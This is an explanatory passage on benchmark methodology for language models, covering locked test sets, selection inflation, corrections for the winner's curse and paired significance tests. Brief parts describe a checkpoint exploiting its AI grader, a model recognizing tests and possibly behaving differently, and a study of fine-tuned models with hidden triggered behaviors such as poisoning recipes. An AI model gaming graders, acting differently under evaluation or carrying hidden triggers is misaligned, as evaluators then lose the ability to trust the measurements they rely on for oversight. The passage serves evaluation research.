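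They recommend treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone puts it online or sends it to a model over the internet. This rule is strict, and they acknowledge that it makes results harder for others to reproduce. A team that runs its own model on its own computers can follow it easily. But if the team uses another company's model as the judge, every locked item goes to that company along with the response, so under this rule the set would count as leaked after one use.

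### How many items to lock

Every item in the locked set is one fewer for choosing the checkpoint. The table shows this trade-off for the team's 400 items and 50 checkpoints, assuming the checkpoints' true scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The gain is how much higher the chosen checkpoint's true score is, on average, than that of a checkpoint picked at random. The last column gives the 95% margin of error of the locked score, using the spread of scores at 86%.

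| Development items | Locked items | Gain from choosing, in points | Margin of error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 350 | 1.3 | ±3.6 |
| 100 | 300 | 1.8 | ±3.9 |
| 200 | 200 | 2.2 | ±4.8 |
| 300 | 100 | 2.5 | ±6.8 |
| 350 | 50 | 2.5 | ±9.6 |

An even split is a sensible default here. Moving another 100 items from the locked set to the development set would improve the chosen checkpoint by about a quarter of a point but widen the locked set's margin of error by 2 points. With only 50 locked items, the team could miss a serious decline.

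The best way to divide items between the development and locked sets depends on how much the candidates differ. Choosing by accuracy gained almost nothing in Chang and colleagues' runs, so a team with similar runs could lock most of its items. But the development set also guides choices about data and prompts, where the differences may be larger. Craswell and colleagues suggest splitting the development set, using one part to choose the checkpoint and another to compare model designs, so that luck in the first choice does not affect the second.

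The locked set also needs enough items of each kind that matters. If 20 of the 200 locked items are requests for medical advice, the standard error of the score on those 20 is nearly 8 points. In a constructed example from Baygin and colleagues, one test set of 18 cases contained a single positive case, so the classifier's 94.4% accuracy on that set was almost no evidence that it could detect positives.

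### A selection set written by a model

Some teams can avoid the trade-off by generating new items for selection and saving the scarce ones for the final measurement. In *PRAGREST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this when they trained language models to understand implied meaning, such as a remark that is really a request. They saved a checkpoint at every step of the reinforcement learning stage and chose among the checkpoints without using any of the four published benchmarks available for testing.

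Park and colleagues had the model they were training write a new batch of questions, separate from the training batch. They sampled 100 questions for each of six kinds of implied meaning and removed any whose context and question also appeared in the training data. All checkpoints of a model answered the same questions once, with randomness switched off. Their rule was to pick the most accurate checkpoint, or the latest one if several tied.

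The original, untrained version of the same model graded the answers in both training and selection. Park and colleagues compared its grades with human judgments on 100 answers, and the two matched on 80. A checkpoint that had learned to give answers the grader wrongly accepts would score well in both training and selection, and adding more items to the selection set would not fix this.

The benchmarks protect against this because they come from other researchers, and three of them have their own answer keys. On those three, the larger of the two main models improved by 5.5 points on average, so most of what it had learned can't have been a way to exploit the judge. It is therefore useful to take the final test items from a separate source, even when the selection set is large and free of copies.

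### Freezing, opening and logging

Before opening the locked set, the team freezes everything that could affect the score. That includes the weights, the prompt, the sampling settings, the limit on response length, any tools the model can use, the scoring code, the answer key and the version of any AI judge.

The software around a model can matter as much as its weights. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents a set of small games whose rules the player must work out. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% unaided and 97.1% with a program that researchers had built around it. They had developed such programs on three other games. On another game in the same collection, the model scored 0.0% with or without the program. A locked score for the weights alone would be almost no help in predicting how the combination performs, and vice versa.

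The team can freeze the files by computing a hash of them, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. The team should also run the complete scoring procedure on the development set before scoring the locked set. Otherwise a crash halfway through the locked items may leave people with partial results and a reason to change something.

The team then opens the locked set once, to test the frozen candidate. TREC's yearly evaluation had an even stronger lock. Research groups submitted their results before the relevance labels existed, so no one could tune a system to those labels. A team can copy this by freezing the candidate before it collects new requests and writes the answer key, though this delays the release.

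The log should record every access, with the date, the person, the candidate's hash, the reason and what the person saw. It should also include crashed runs and quick checks, which can influence later decisions as much as an official test. Baygin and colleagues add that a version history and a prewritten rule for when the set may be opened let outsiders check that the team kept selection and testing separate.

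### Public tests with private items

The ARC-AGI tests show how a private set can become less reliable when many people receive scores on it. The first version had 100 private visual puzzles. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), four competitions used the same puzzles to give contestants interim scores and reported about 10,000 scores in all. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) warns that so much feedback could have tuned programs to the quirks of those puzzles.

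The remedy was to use separate sets for interim and final scores. The third version has 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models over the internet, and 55 fully private ones for the competition. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the Foundation releases only aggregate scores for the private and semi-private games.

The current policy, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize Verified*, requires companies to agree not to retain any test data and states that the tests are not a tool for iterative development. As on Chatbot Arena, one gap remains. The Foundation promises to publish an unreleased model's score within 30 days of the model's public release, so no deadline applies to a variant that a company tests and then drops.

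Kaggle, which also keeps public and private scores apart, limits how many entries can benefit from luck on the private part. Packt's *Developing Kaggle Notebooks* explains that contestants choose two final submissions, and Kaggle scores those two on the reserved items. In one DrivenData competition, the host instead automatically counted each contestant's best private score from all their submissions, although nobody could see those scores during the contest, according to *Increase submissions limit*, a thread on the company's forum. With 50 equally good entries, the best private score is expected to exceed their true score by four times as much as with two.

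Even under Kaggle's rule, the organizer uses the private set to pick the winner from all the teams, so the winning team's private score is slightly too high on average. A company that wants to use the winning model should test it again on other items.

### Whether the locked items should resemble the others

In the running example, both sets come from the same population, so a drop from one score to the other is easy to interpret. The ARC Prize Foundation, by contrast, deliberately made the private games in the third version of its benchmark different from the public ones. It did so because a company can now generate millions of puzzles similar to the public ones, have a model solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful attempts. The model then no longer has to work out anything new to solve private puzzles of the same kind. Sculley and colleagues also argue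 that tests of generative AI should measure success on truly unfamiliar problems.

The size of a drop from public to private scores doesn't show how much of it comes from overfitting. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found drops of 10% to 20% on ARC puzzles, though only 13 of the 66 papers it reviewed reported both scores. In the first version of the test, the public puzzles were generally easier, which may explain at least part of the drop.

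The choice of locked items depends on what the developer wants to claim. A team releasing an assistant mainly needs to know how the assistant will handle the requests it will receive, so the locked items should resemble those requests. If the team also wants to claim that the assistant copes with unfamiliar problems, it should write a second set to test that and report the two scores separately.

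### Retiring a locked set

Once the team has acted on a locked result, it should move those items to the development set and lock new ones. The old items are still useful there, so the main extra work is writing replacements. A team that releases four times a year and has 800 items could use 200 unopened items for each release, with a standard error of about 2.5 points, or reuse all 800 every time, with a standard error of 1.2. Reuse gives a more precise score, but after the first release that score may be biased by an unknown amount.

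New items are rarely exactly as hard as the old ones, as the rebuilt ImageNet test showed, so the team should run both its current assistant and the new candidate on the new set instead of comparing the candidate with an old score. Google similarly warns in its model card that its results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards because of improved evaluations and updated query sets.

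A test set can also become less useful while it stays secret, because new models may have trained on similar material. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that this happened to its first two tests. It cites a transcript in which Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the numbers in a grid by the colors that ARC puzzles assign to them, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colors. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC material, but not that Google targeted the test, since the public puzzles and discussions of them use the same colors.

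The Foundation responds by releasing a new version roughly once a year and tracking the gap between public and semi-private scores. Public tasks are more exposed to overfitting, so if the gap narrows, the semi-private tasks may have become exposed too. But the gap also narrows when models approach 100% on both sets. Interpreting it requires knowing which set is harder, and the Foundation's documents are inconsistent on this for the third version. The April 2026 paper describes the public games as intentionally easier, while the current policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones.

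### What AI companies disclose

Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that normally describes a model's tests. A Google spokesperson replied that the model had undergone both "development evaluations" and "assurance evaluations" before release. These names resemble the distinction between development and locked sets, but they don't establish whether Google could retrain a model after a poor assurance result and then repeat the same test.

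To correct a published score for selection, a reader needs to know how many checkpoints the company compared, which items it used to choose between them, how often it had used the final test and whether it changed the model afterwards. Much of this can be reported briefly. Park and colleagues describe their selection set, scoring method and tie-breaking rule in less than a page.

A newer approach uses technical means to keep test items from the developer. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot in which outside organizations, including Singapore's AI Safety Institute and MLCommons, test a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential benchmarks inside a cryptographic "box". Google describes the pilot as the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary model of this class. The method is meant to make later training on the items impossible, whereas ARC's semi-private set depends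 on companies keeping their promise to delete the data. The method cannot by itself prevent adaptive reuse.

### Limits of a locked score

A locked score is evidence about the population the items came from, and a model can fail badly outside it. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes a contest to detect illegal waste dumping. All the methods did acceptably on the test set, but none had a better F1 score than random guessing on a separate challenge set. The F1 score combines false alarms and missed cases in one measure. If the team's locked items all come from office workers writing in English, the team learns little from a pass about how the assistant will serve teenagers or people writing in Portuguese.

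The score also applies to one frozen candidate, and training again with the same method may give a different result. Park and colleagues' larger model scored 86.5% in its main run on a benchmark of indirect answers to yes-or-no questions, but averaged 85.1% over three independent runs, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Craswell and colleagues recommend several training runs when comparing methods and not just particular models.

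Finally, a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in ordinary use. The Gemini transcript shows that a model can recognize a kind of test from its format alone, but it does not show that the model behaved differently as a result. Locking the items does not help, because new items in the same format look just as much like a test. The team can make tests harder to recognize by building locked items from real requests, in the form users send them. It can also check a sample of the assistant's responses to users after release.

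## Estimating the winner's score from reused items

A locked set is expensive when an expert has to write or grade every item, and a team with only 200 items may want to use all of them to choose its checkpoint. The team must then estimate the winner's true score from the same items it used to pick the winner. Several methods can help, but they require extra computing or stronger assumptions.

### The checkpoint or the procedure

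A team about to release a checkpoint wants to know that checkpoint's true score. A team deciding whether to use the same search again wants something else, the average true score of whatever the search returns. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, write this average as

θ(B) = E[true score of the candidate returned by a search with budget B],

where E covers new draws of the development items and the randomness of the search itself.

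In the running example, with the spread of true scores (1.5 points) and the correlation (0.5) assumed earlier, choosing on 200 items selects a checkpoint with a true score of 88.2% on average. The true score of any one selected checkpoint is typically about 1.2 points above or below that. Even with a perfect estimate of the procedure's average, the team would still be uncertain by about 1.2 points about the true score of the checkpoint it is releasing.

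### Repeated splitting

The matched-half procedure, which Chang and colleagues used to measure inflation, takes the least computing of these methods. The team chooses a checkpoint using a random half of the items, scores it on the other half, then swaps the halves and repeats, averaging the scores over many splits. This adds very little computing if the team has saved every checkpoint's answers.

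Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, trained a small add-on that gets a fine-tuned model to describe behavior hidden in it, such as switching to French after a certain code word. They chose a checkpoint using their own test prompts and checked that choice with 200 random splits of the prompts. Each setting had eight checkpoints and 100 prompts. In each split, they picked the checkpoint with the highest success rate on 50 prompts and recorded its success rate on the other 50.

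In six of seven settings, the checkpoint that won most often was the one Kutsyk and Zieliński reported. The exception was a model trained to slip poisonous ingredients into fish recipes. There, the checkpoint from step 125 won 156 of the 200 splits, but they kept the one from step 25 because it described the behavior in more general terms. The two checkpoints' success rates were within a point of each other, so this choice did not inflate the reported rate. But the paper also reports how general the descriptions were, and the splits did not test whether selection affected that result.

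In every setting, the held-out success rate was within 0.3 points of the reported one. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a checkpoint's average over random halves of the prompts must be close to its average over all of them. The two rates will therefore be close whenever the same checkpoint keeps winning. The repeated wins are more useful evidence, since they suggest that the choice did not depend on a few lucky prompts.

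Splitting the same prompts more times does not add data. At a success rate of 66%, the standard error on 100 prompts is 4.7 points, however many times the researchers split them. Chang and colleagues therefore averaged their 200 splits within each training run before calculating any interval, and did not count the splits as separate observations.

Suo and colleagues, who also swapped the two groups of items, warn that neither group is an untouched test set. Their formulas also show that on group A, the checkpoint chosen on A scores at least as high as the one chosen on B, and the reverse holds on group B. The average score on the items used to choose the checkpoint can therefore never be lower than the average after swapping, so only the size of the gap is informative.

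Splitting also measures a slightly worse procedure than the one the team will use, because each choice uses only half the items. In the running example, this lowers the score by about 0.4 points.

### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation repeats the whole search, not just the final choice. The team divides its items into, say, five parts. It sets one part aside, runs the entire search on the other four and scores the returned candidate on the part it set aside. It does this for each part in turn and averages the five results. The team tests on every item once, and never tests a candidate on items it used to choose that candidate.

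If all 50 checkpoints existed before anyone scored them, the team can easily repeat the search by comparing saved scores. If earlier scores influenced the training, the team has to train again for each part. It also has to automate its decisions, because an engineer who remembers which items failed cannot repeat the search as if those items were new.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues give an example with 1,101 law questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A program searched for good prompts for a small Qwen model. It ran 20 complete searches, using four random seeds for each of five parts of the question set. The prompts it returned averaged 32.4% on the questions set aside.

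As Sunaryono notes, nested cross-validation estimates the performance of the selection procedure rather than of the deployed model. The search in each fold may return a different prompt, and a team would normally search once more on all its items and release another prompt.

Sunaryono's own method, BRIDGE, uses a similar separation to decide whether to accept an update. It divides 1,800 labeled items into three parts. For each part in turn, it chooses an update using the other two and tests it on that part. It then resamples the test results 20,000 times to estimate how much the average gain varies. BRIDGE accepts only if the 5th percentile of the average gain exceeds a minimum set in advance. If it accepts, it chooses the update again using all 1,800 items.

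On Sunaryono's five collections, at most 1.7% of the updates that BRIDGE accepted were false improvements, compared with at least 12.5% under the simple rule of accepting any measured gain. BRIDGE accepts fewer updates, but that alone does not explain the difference, because random samples of the same number of updates accepted by the simple rule contained more false improvements. With 200 items instead of 1,800, BRIDGE would reject many more real improvements.

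### Shrinking the winner's lead

To estimate the true score of the actual winner, a team can multiply its lead over the average checkpoint by the reliability ratio. This needs two quantities from the existing scores. Suppose the 50 measured scores have a variance of 5.25 (in squared points), and a typical pair of checkpoints disagrees on 24 of the 200 items, which implies an error variance of about 3.0. The remaining 2.25 is then real variation, and the reliability is 2.25/5.25, or 0.43. If the average is 86.0% and the winner scored 91.2%, its estimated true score is

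86.0 + 0.43 × 5.2 = 88.2%.

Fifty scores give only a rough estimate of a variance. If the variance estimate here were off by one standard error in either direction, the reliability would be about 0.28 or 0.52, and the estimate of the winner's score would be 87.5% or 88.7%. The error that all the checkpoints share, typically 1.7 points in this example, is a larger source of uncertainty. Shrinking the winner's score toward the average does not reduce this error, because the average contains it too.

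### Inference on winners

Shrinkage assumes that the candidates' true scores follow a roughly normal distribution. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) corrects the winner's score without assuming anything about how the true scores are distributed. Its method, which *Valuing Winners* summarizes, uses the fact that the candidate won.

The calculation is simplest when errors are independent and normal. If the winner scored x and the runner-up scored c, the winner's score could not have been below c, or it would not have won. For any possible true score t and standard error e, the chance of a score of at least x, given that it exceeded c, is

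[1 − Φ((x − t)/e)] / [1 − Φ((c − t)/e)].

The corrected estimate is the value of t that makes this chance one half. The 95% interval contains every t for which the chance is between 2.5% and 97.5%. For a winning score of 92% on 200 items, with a standard error of 2.45 points, both the estimate and the interval depend heavily on the runner-up's score.

| Lead over the runner-up | Corrected estimate | 95% interval |
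|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 91.5% | 84% to 97% |
| 1 point | 88.5% | 70% to 96% |
| Half a point (one item) | 84.1% | 48% to 96% |

The uncorrected interval would be 87% to 97%. The correction barely changes the estimate when the winner has a clear lead. But a one-item lead makes the interval almost useless, because a checkpoint with a much lower true score would also land just above 91.5% in the rare cases when it exceeded that score. *Valuing Winners* notes that near ties can even make the interval infinitely long.

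*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) illustrates the problem with a simple rule. Suppose the team tests whether each checkpoint beats a fixed mark, such as 85%, and gets a p-value for each. At the 10% level, the winner passes the conditional method only if its p-value is less than a tenth of the next smallest. For example, a winner with a p-value of 0.001 fails if the runner-up's is 0.005.

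Near ties are common among checkpoints. If 50 checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the top two scores will be about one point apart on average, as in the middle row of the table. Andrews and colleagues therefore developed a hybrid method, which first computes an interval wide enough to hold for all 50 checkpoints at once, then keeps the conditional interval within it. If the team assigns a tenth of its 5% error allowance to the wide interval, the lower limit for a winner scoring 92% can't fall below about 82.5%.

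*Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) points out that the hybrid's intervals contain the winner's true score in 95% of all repetitions, but not necessarily in 95% of the repetitions that a particular checkpoint wins, a loss few teams would mind.

The choice among methods is not settled. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024), by Zrnic and Fithian, notes that the hybrid assumes normal errors with a covariance the team knows or can estimate. The hybrid's interval also stays slightly too wide when one candidate is far ahead, because part of the error allowance goes to the wide interval. In the simulations of *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (2022), the hybrid's width varied a lot between repetitions, though less than that of the purely conditional method. Yet *Infer-and-widen, or not?* found that locally simultaneous inference gave wider intervals on average than the hybrid in every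 setting it simulated.

All these corrections treat the list of candidates as fixed, so they do not cover checkpoints that the team created in response to earlier scores on the same items.

### SIREN

SIREN, the method that Zhang, Zhou and colleagues propose, is meant for use after such a search. It needs an evaluation pool that the search did not touch, but it uses that pool both to choose among the finalists and to report a score. It works as follows:

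1. Finish the search and freeze a shortlist of candidates.
2. Split the evaluation pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
3. Give each candidate a weight that rises with its score on the scoring half. A candidate with score s gets a weight proportional to e^(s/τ), where the "temperature" τ controls how strongly the weights favor high scores.
4. Average the candidates' scores on the held-out half, using those weights.
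5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for ten splits and average the results.
6. To get an interval, give every item a random weight, work out how the estimate would shift, and do this 2,000 times.

Step 6 accounts for an item's effect on the result through both the held-out scores and the weights. Leaving out the effect through the weights made the intervals too narrow in some simulations, where nominal 95% intervals contained the true value as little as 91.7% of the time.

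SIREN uses gradual weights to handle near ties. If it simply took the top candidate, one item could switch the choice completely, and the approximation behind the interval would no longer hold. In a simulation with candidates of similar quality, coverage fell to 89.8% with a hard choice but stayed between 93.7% and 96.0% with gradual weights.

The main experiment used 11 open-weight models, four search budgets and two search methods (random search and DSPy, a library for optimizing prompts). It compared the tuned prompt's reported score with a reference value, and checked whether the report correctly showed the tuned prompt as better or worse than the default.

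| Subject and search method | Best score minus reference, in points | Correct direction, best score | Correct direction, SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, random search | +3.06 | 21 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Math, DSPy | +1.43 | 33 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | 15 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | 40 of 44 | 40 of 44 |

This comparison favors SIREN, because the reference is the expected result of SIREN's own soft selection rule. That rule also weights prompts almost equally. Scores run from 0 to 1 and τ was 1, so in a shortlist of ten with one prompt at 40% and nine at 30%, the best prompt gets 10.9% of the weight, compared with 10% under equal weighting. This puts the reference close to the plain average of the shortlist. A team that deploys its best prompt should usually do better than that average, so much of the 3.06 points may be real.

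Zhang, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the problem and also judge each method against its own target. On that measure, the average error was 0.22 points for reporting the best score and 0.24 for SIREN, and both got the direction right in 165 of 176 cases. Splitting the items once, then choosing on one half and reporting on the other, did much worse, with an average error of 1.28 points and the right direction in 126 cases. This second comparison probably makes reporting the best score look more accurate than it is, because it redraws items from the observed results as if they were the whole population, so any luck in those results counts as real quality.

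A simulation with equally good candidates is a fairer test because hard and soft selection then have the same true score. With 500 items and 50 candidates, the best score was 4.29 points too high, and its ordinary 95% interval contained the true score only 49.3% of the time. Intervals centered on SIREN's estimate contained it about 95% of the time.

SIREN thus removes the inflation, but it estimates the score of a soft rule that few teams would follow. The team could lower τ to put more weight on the top checkpoint, but this brings back the difficulty with near ties. On the law questions used for nested cross-validation, SIREN's estimate was also 0.66 points higher than the soft rule's result on the held-out questions, though this difference may be due to chance.

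### When the old model's luck protects against a bad update

A team may not need the winner's score at all if it only wants to know whether a new model beats it. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, show that the old items can then be safe to reuse. In their setting, a team has picked its current model as the best of several on a set of items, and later trains an update from it. On those items,

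measured gain − true gain = new model's luck − old model's luck.

The old model won partly by luck, so its score on the reused items is too high and the update's gain usually looks too small. Similarly, in Hu and Tang's lock-in, an instruction that scored high by luck kept later instructions from replacing it.

Reuse also saves evaluations. The team has stored the old model's answers, so each reused item needs only one new answer, while each fresh item needs one from each model. With 256 old items, 256 new evaluations give 256 pairs, compared with 128 on fresh items. With 334 evaluations, the team can cover the 256 old items and 39 fresh ones, for 295 pairs instead of the 167 it would get with fresh items alone.

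A bias in the safe direction on average does not by itself limit false upgrades. Chen and Li give the example of a new model that has a 10% chance of fixing all five linked items and a 90% chance of breaking all five. The model is much worse on average, yet an exact paired test at the 5% level would accept it 10% of the time.

Their proof therefore deals with the whole distribution of results. The test uses only discordant items, and if the update is no better than the old model, each of these favors the update with a probability of at most one half. If one reused item changed from favoring the old model to favoring the update, the old model would lose a mark and be less likely to have won the original selection. Knowing that it did win can therefore only lower the probability that a large number of items favor the update. The false-upgrade rate stays at or below 5%, however strongly the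 original candidates' answers are correlated.

The guarantee has several conditions:

- The items are independent draws from one population, which rules out groups of related questions.
- The team marks answers right or wrong, by the same standard in the original selection and in the test.
- The current model had the highest score on the reused items, with a fixed rule for ties.
- The team fixed the update's training recipe, data and random seeds without using results on those items.
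- The team fixed the number of pairs in advance.

The guarantee fails if the team also uses the reused items to choose the new model. Chen and Li construct a case with 19 items and two updates that are exactly as good as the old model. The test would accept each update on its own 2.8% of the time, but it accepts the higher scorer 5.3% of the time. Choosing among 50 new checkpoints could raise that rate much further. The guarantee can also fail if the team chose the old model by some other score, such as one with partial marks. The guarantee covers only one update, so errors can accumulate over a series of updates.

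In Chen and Li's experiments, the old models' scores were 1.3 to 3.3 points too high, and reuse understated the updates' gains by 1.1 to 1.8 points on average. The extra pairs make up for this bias only if the true gain is large enough. By their approximation, reusing 256 items with 256 evaluations detects more real improvements only if the bias is less than about 29% of the true gain. With the biases they measured, the gain would have to be at least 4 to 6 points.

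They tested the method on 48 updates of models that sort bank customers' messages, half of them trained well and half trained in ways likely to cause harm. With 256 evaluations each, the test on reused items accepted 22 of the 24 good updates, and a test on fresh items accepted 21. Neither accepted any bad updates. The resulting difference in accuracy was 0.23 points, with an interval from −0.90 to 1.36. On 64 updates for a grammar task, with 334 evaluations each, accuracy was 0.22 points lower with reused items, again a difference that chance could explain.

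Reuse did better in a retrospective analysis of 112 earlier updates, accepting 99 compared with 86 and raising accuracy by 1.03 points. All 112 had improved accuracy on separate test items, so a test that accepted more of them would look better.

The clearest benefit was a chance to stop early. An item the old model answered correctly can't count in the update's favor, so a bad update soon reaches a point where it would fail whatever the remaining results were. Stopping there would have avoided an average of 96 of the 256 evaluations in the banking study, compared with 48 for the fresh test, without changing any decision.

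The team with 50 new checkpoints could still use this method if it chose among them using separate items. It could then compare the chosen checkpoint with the current assistant on the items originally used to select that assistant.

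## Paired examples and confidence intervals

A team deciding whether to replace its assistant needs to know the difference between the two models' scores more than either score alone. Suppose the current assistant, A, answers 80% of 1,000 locked items correctly, and the frozen candidate, B, answers 82%. That two-point lead is fairly strong evidence that B is better if both models were tested on the same items, but weak evidence if they were tested on different ones.

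### The same items for both models

If A and B had answered separate random sets of 1,000 items, the errors in their scores would be independent and the variances would add up:

standard error = √(0.80 × 0.20/1000 + 0.82 × 0.18/1000) = 1.75 points.

The 95% interval for B's lead would be 2 ± 3.4 points, or −1.4 to 5.4. B might simply have drawn the easier set.

When both models answer the same items, an unusually easy set raises both scores and mostly cancels out of the difference. The team can also see where the models differ:

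| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 780 | 20 |
| A wrong | 40 | 160 |

Give each item a value D, which is +1 if only B is right, −1 if only A is right and 0 otherwise. The average of D is B's lead, d = (40 − 20)/1000 = 0.02. D² is 1 on discordant items and 0 on the rest, so its average is the share of discordant items, q = 60/1000 = 0.06. A variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so D has variance q − d². Averaging over n independent items gives

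variance of the difference = (q − d²)/n.

In this example, the variance of the estimated difference is 0.0596/1000, so the standard error is 0.77 points and the 95% confidence interval is about 0.5 to 3.5 points. Testing the models on separate sets would require about 5,200 items for each model to reach the same precision.

Separate intervals for the two scores hide this. A's would run from 77.5% to 82.5% and B's from 79.6% to 84.4%. These intervals overlap a good deal, even though the interval for the difference excludes zero.

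Pairing reduces the standard error most when the models usually succeed and fail on the same questions. In the example, the paired standard error is 44% of the unpaired one. The 2026 paper *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* used the same 100 questions to compare models before and after fine-tuning, and found paired standard errors between 18% and 91% of the unpaired ones.

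A reader who has only the published totals cannot do any of this. *evalci* reanalyzes the MMLU scores of nine models from a published table and has to treat them as separate samples, because the answers to individual questions are not public. After correction for all 36 possible pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking are not significant. The smallest is 0.8 points, between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its unpaired standard error is about 0.37 points, but if the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the paired standard error would be 0.26 points and the gap would probably have been significant.

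### McNemar's test

McNemar's test uses only the discordant items. If neither model is better, each of the 60 is equally likely to favor A or B, like the toss of a coin. The exact version of the test adds up the chances of a split at least as lopsided as 40 to 20, in either direction:

p = 2 × [C(60, 40) + C(60, 41) + … + C(60, 60)] / 2⁶⁰ = 0.013,

where C(60, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from 60. The test for separate samples would give 0.25 for the same scores.

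Because counts are whole numbers, the exact test's error rate usually falls below 5% rather than matching it. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated false positive rates in 9,595 settings with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact test's rate never exceeded 3.7%. They prefer the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the exact split observed, here 0.0036, from the exact p-value, giving 0.010. Its error rate never exceeded 5% in these settings, though this isn't guaranteed in general. The error rate of a normal approximation, which divides the difference of 20 by √60, reached 5.4%.

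The choice between the exact test and its mid-p version matters most on small sets. Suppose two checkpoints in the running example get different results on 24 of the team's 200 locked items. The exact test requires a split of 18 to 6 for significance, which is a lead of 6 points. With the mid-p version, 17 to 7 is enough, a lead of 5 points. Fagerland and colleagues advise against ever reporting the exact test, but Chen and Li chose it for their upgrade rule because they wanted a proof that false upgrades stay below 5%. Either test is defensible if the team picks it before seeing the split.

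### How many items a comparison needs

A two-sided test at the 5% level finds a difference when the measured lead is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To pass that mark 80% of the time, the true lead must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 in all. For small differences d² is negligible, so d = 2.80 × √(q/n), which gives

n = 7.85 × q/d².

If the two models differ in correctness on 6% of items, detecting a one-point difference in accuracy takes about 4,700 items. With separate samples at these accuracies, each model would need about 24,000.

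| Discordant items | Items needed to detect 1 point | Smallest lead detectable with 200 items |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2,400 | 3.4 points |
| 6% | 4,700 | 4.9 points |
| 12% | 9,400 | 6.9 points |
| 24% | 18,800 | 9.7 points |

The team can estimate q by counting disagreements on its development set. If q is 12%, a locked set of 200 items is large enough to detect a serious decline but usually too small to detect the differences of a point or two that separate neighboring checkpoints.

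A test that is too small also exaggerates the differences it detects. If B's true lead were one point, a comparison on 1,000 items, 6% of them discordant, would detect it only a quarter of the time. The measured lead must exceed 1.5 points to be significant, so every detection would overstate the true lead by at least half.

Miller gives a more general formula, which also works for partial marks, and concludes from a made-up example that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions. In the example, two models have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, with a correlation of 0.5. Miller puts the variance of the difference at 1/9, but it should be 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, so detecting a three-point difference takes 727 questions instead of 969. Miller's advice is still reasonable for differences of that size, but detecting a one-point difference takes nine times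 as many questions.

### Several answers to each item

Some disagreements between two models come only from randomness in their answers. The 2026 study *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* gave Opus 5 the same 18 flawed items twice. The model rejected nine the first time and eight the second, but its verdict changed on seven items. Two identical models can therefore have a large share of discordant items.

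When the team collects several answers per item to reduce noise, the analyst first averages each model's marks on each item, then subtracts one model's average from the other's and computes the standard error from those per-item differences. Treating four answers to each of 1,000 items as 4,000 independent results would make the confidence interval too narrow.

On HumanEval, a programming test with only 164 problems, Wang shows that two typical models scoring near 50% must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant if the analyst ignores the pairing, and by 8 with pairing. With pairing and many answers per problem, 2 to 4 points are enough. For the pair of training runs on SWE-bench Verified, a paired comparison at a single checkpoint gave a lead of 1.7 standard errors, which was not significant. Averaging each run's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the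 lead to 3.5 standard errors. That is good evidence about which run was better, but not about which of the ten checkpoints to release.

With enough sampled answers, even a tiny difference between models becomes statistically significant. Wang imagines two models that answer every true-or-false question correctly 60% and 61% of the time. Repeated sampling will eventually show that the second is better, but if each model answered many times and took its own majority answer, both would score 100%. When testing, the team should sample and combine answers the way the finished assistant will.

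### Bootstrap intervals

The bootstrap estimates an interval by simulation. The computer draws 1,000 items at random from the original 1,000, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps A's and B's marks on each item together, recalculates B's lead, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95% of these leads.

Bootstrapping the worked example gives an interval close to the formula's 0.5 to 3.5 points. Wang proves that the bootstrap variance is exactly q − d² per item, so the formula is simpler and just as good here. Bootstrapping is more useful for scores that aren't plain averages, such as F1. Drawing A's items and B's items separately is a serious mistake because it discards the pairing.

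The right unit to redraw depends on the claim. For a claim about two frozen checkpoints, it is the item. Chang and colleagues wanted to know whether a selection rule works across training runs, so they redrew whole configurations of model, task and training method 20,000 times, keeping all the runs of a configuration together. Redrawing only the items would have supported a claim about those particular runs only.

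### Items that come in groups

Grouped items make a difference between scores look more precise than it is, just as they do for a single score. Suppose the 1,000 items are five questions on each of 200 documents.

Miller gives a standard error that allows for this. For each group, add up D − d over its items, so that wins on the same document accumulate before squaring:

standard error = (1/n) × √(sum of the squared group totals).

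With groups of five, this multiplies the variance by about 1 + 4ρ, where ρ is now the correlation between the values of D within a document. If ρ is 0.1, the interval for B's lead widens to between 0.2 and 3.8 points. If ρ is about 0.19, the interval reaches zero. McNemar's test doesn't account for groups, so its p-value of 0.013 would be too small in either case.

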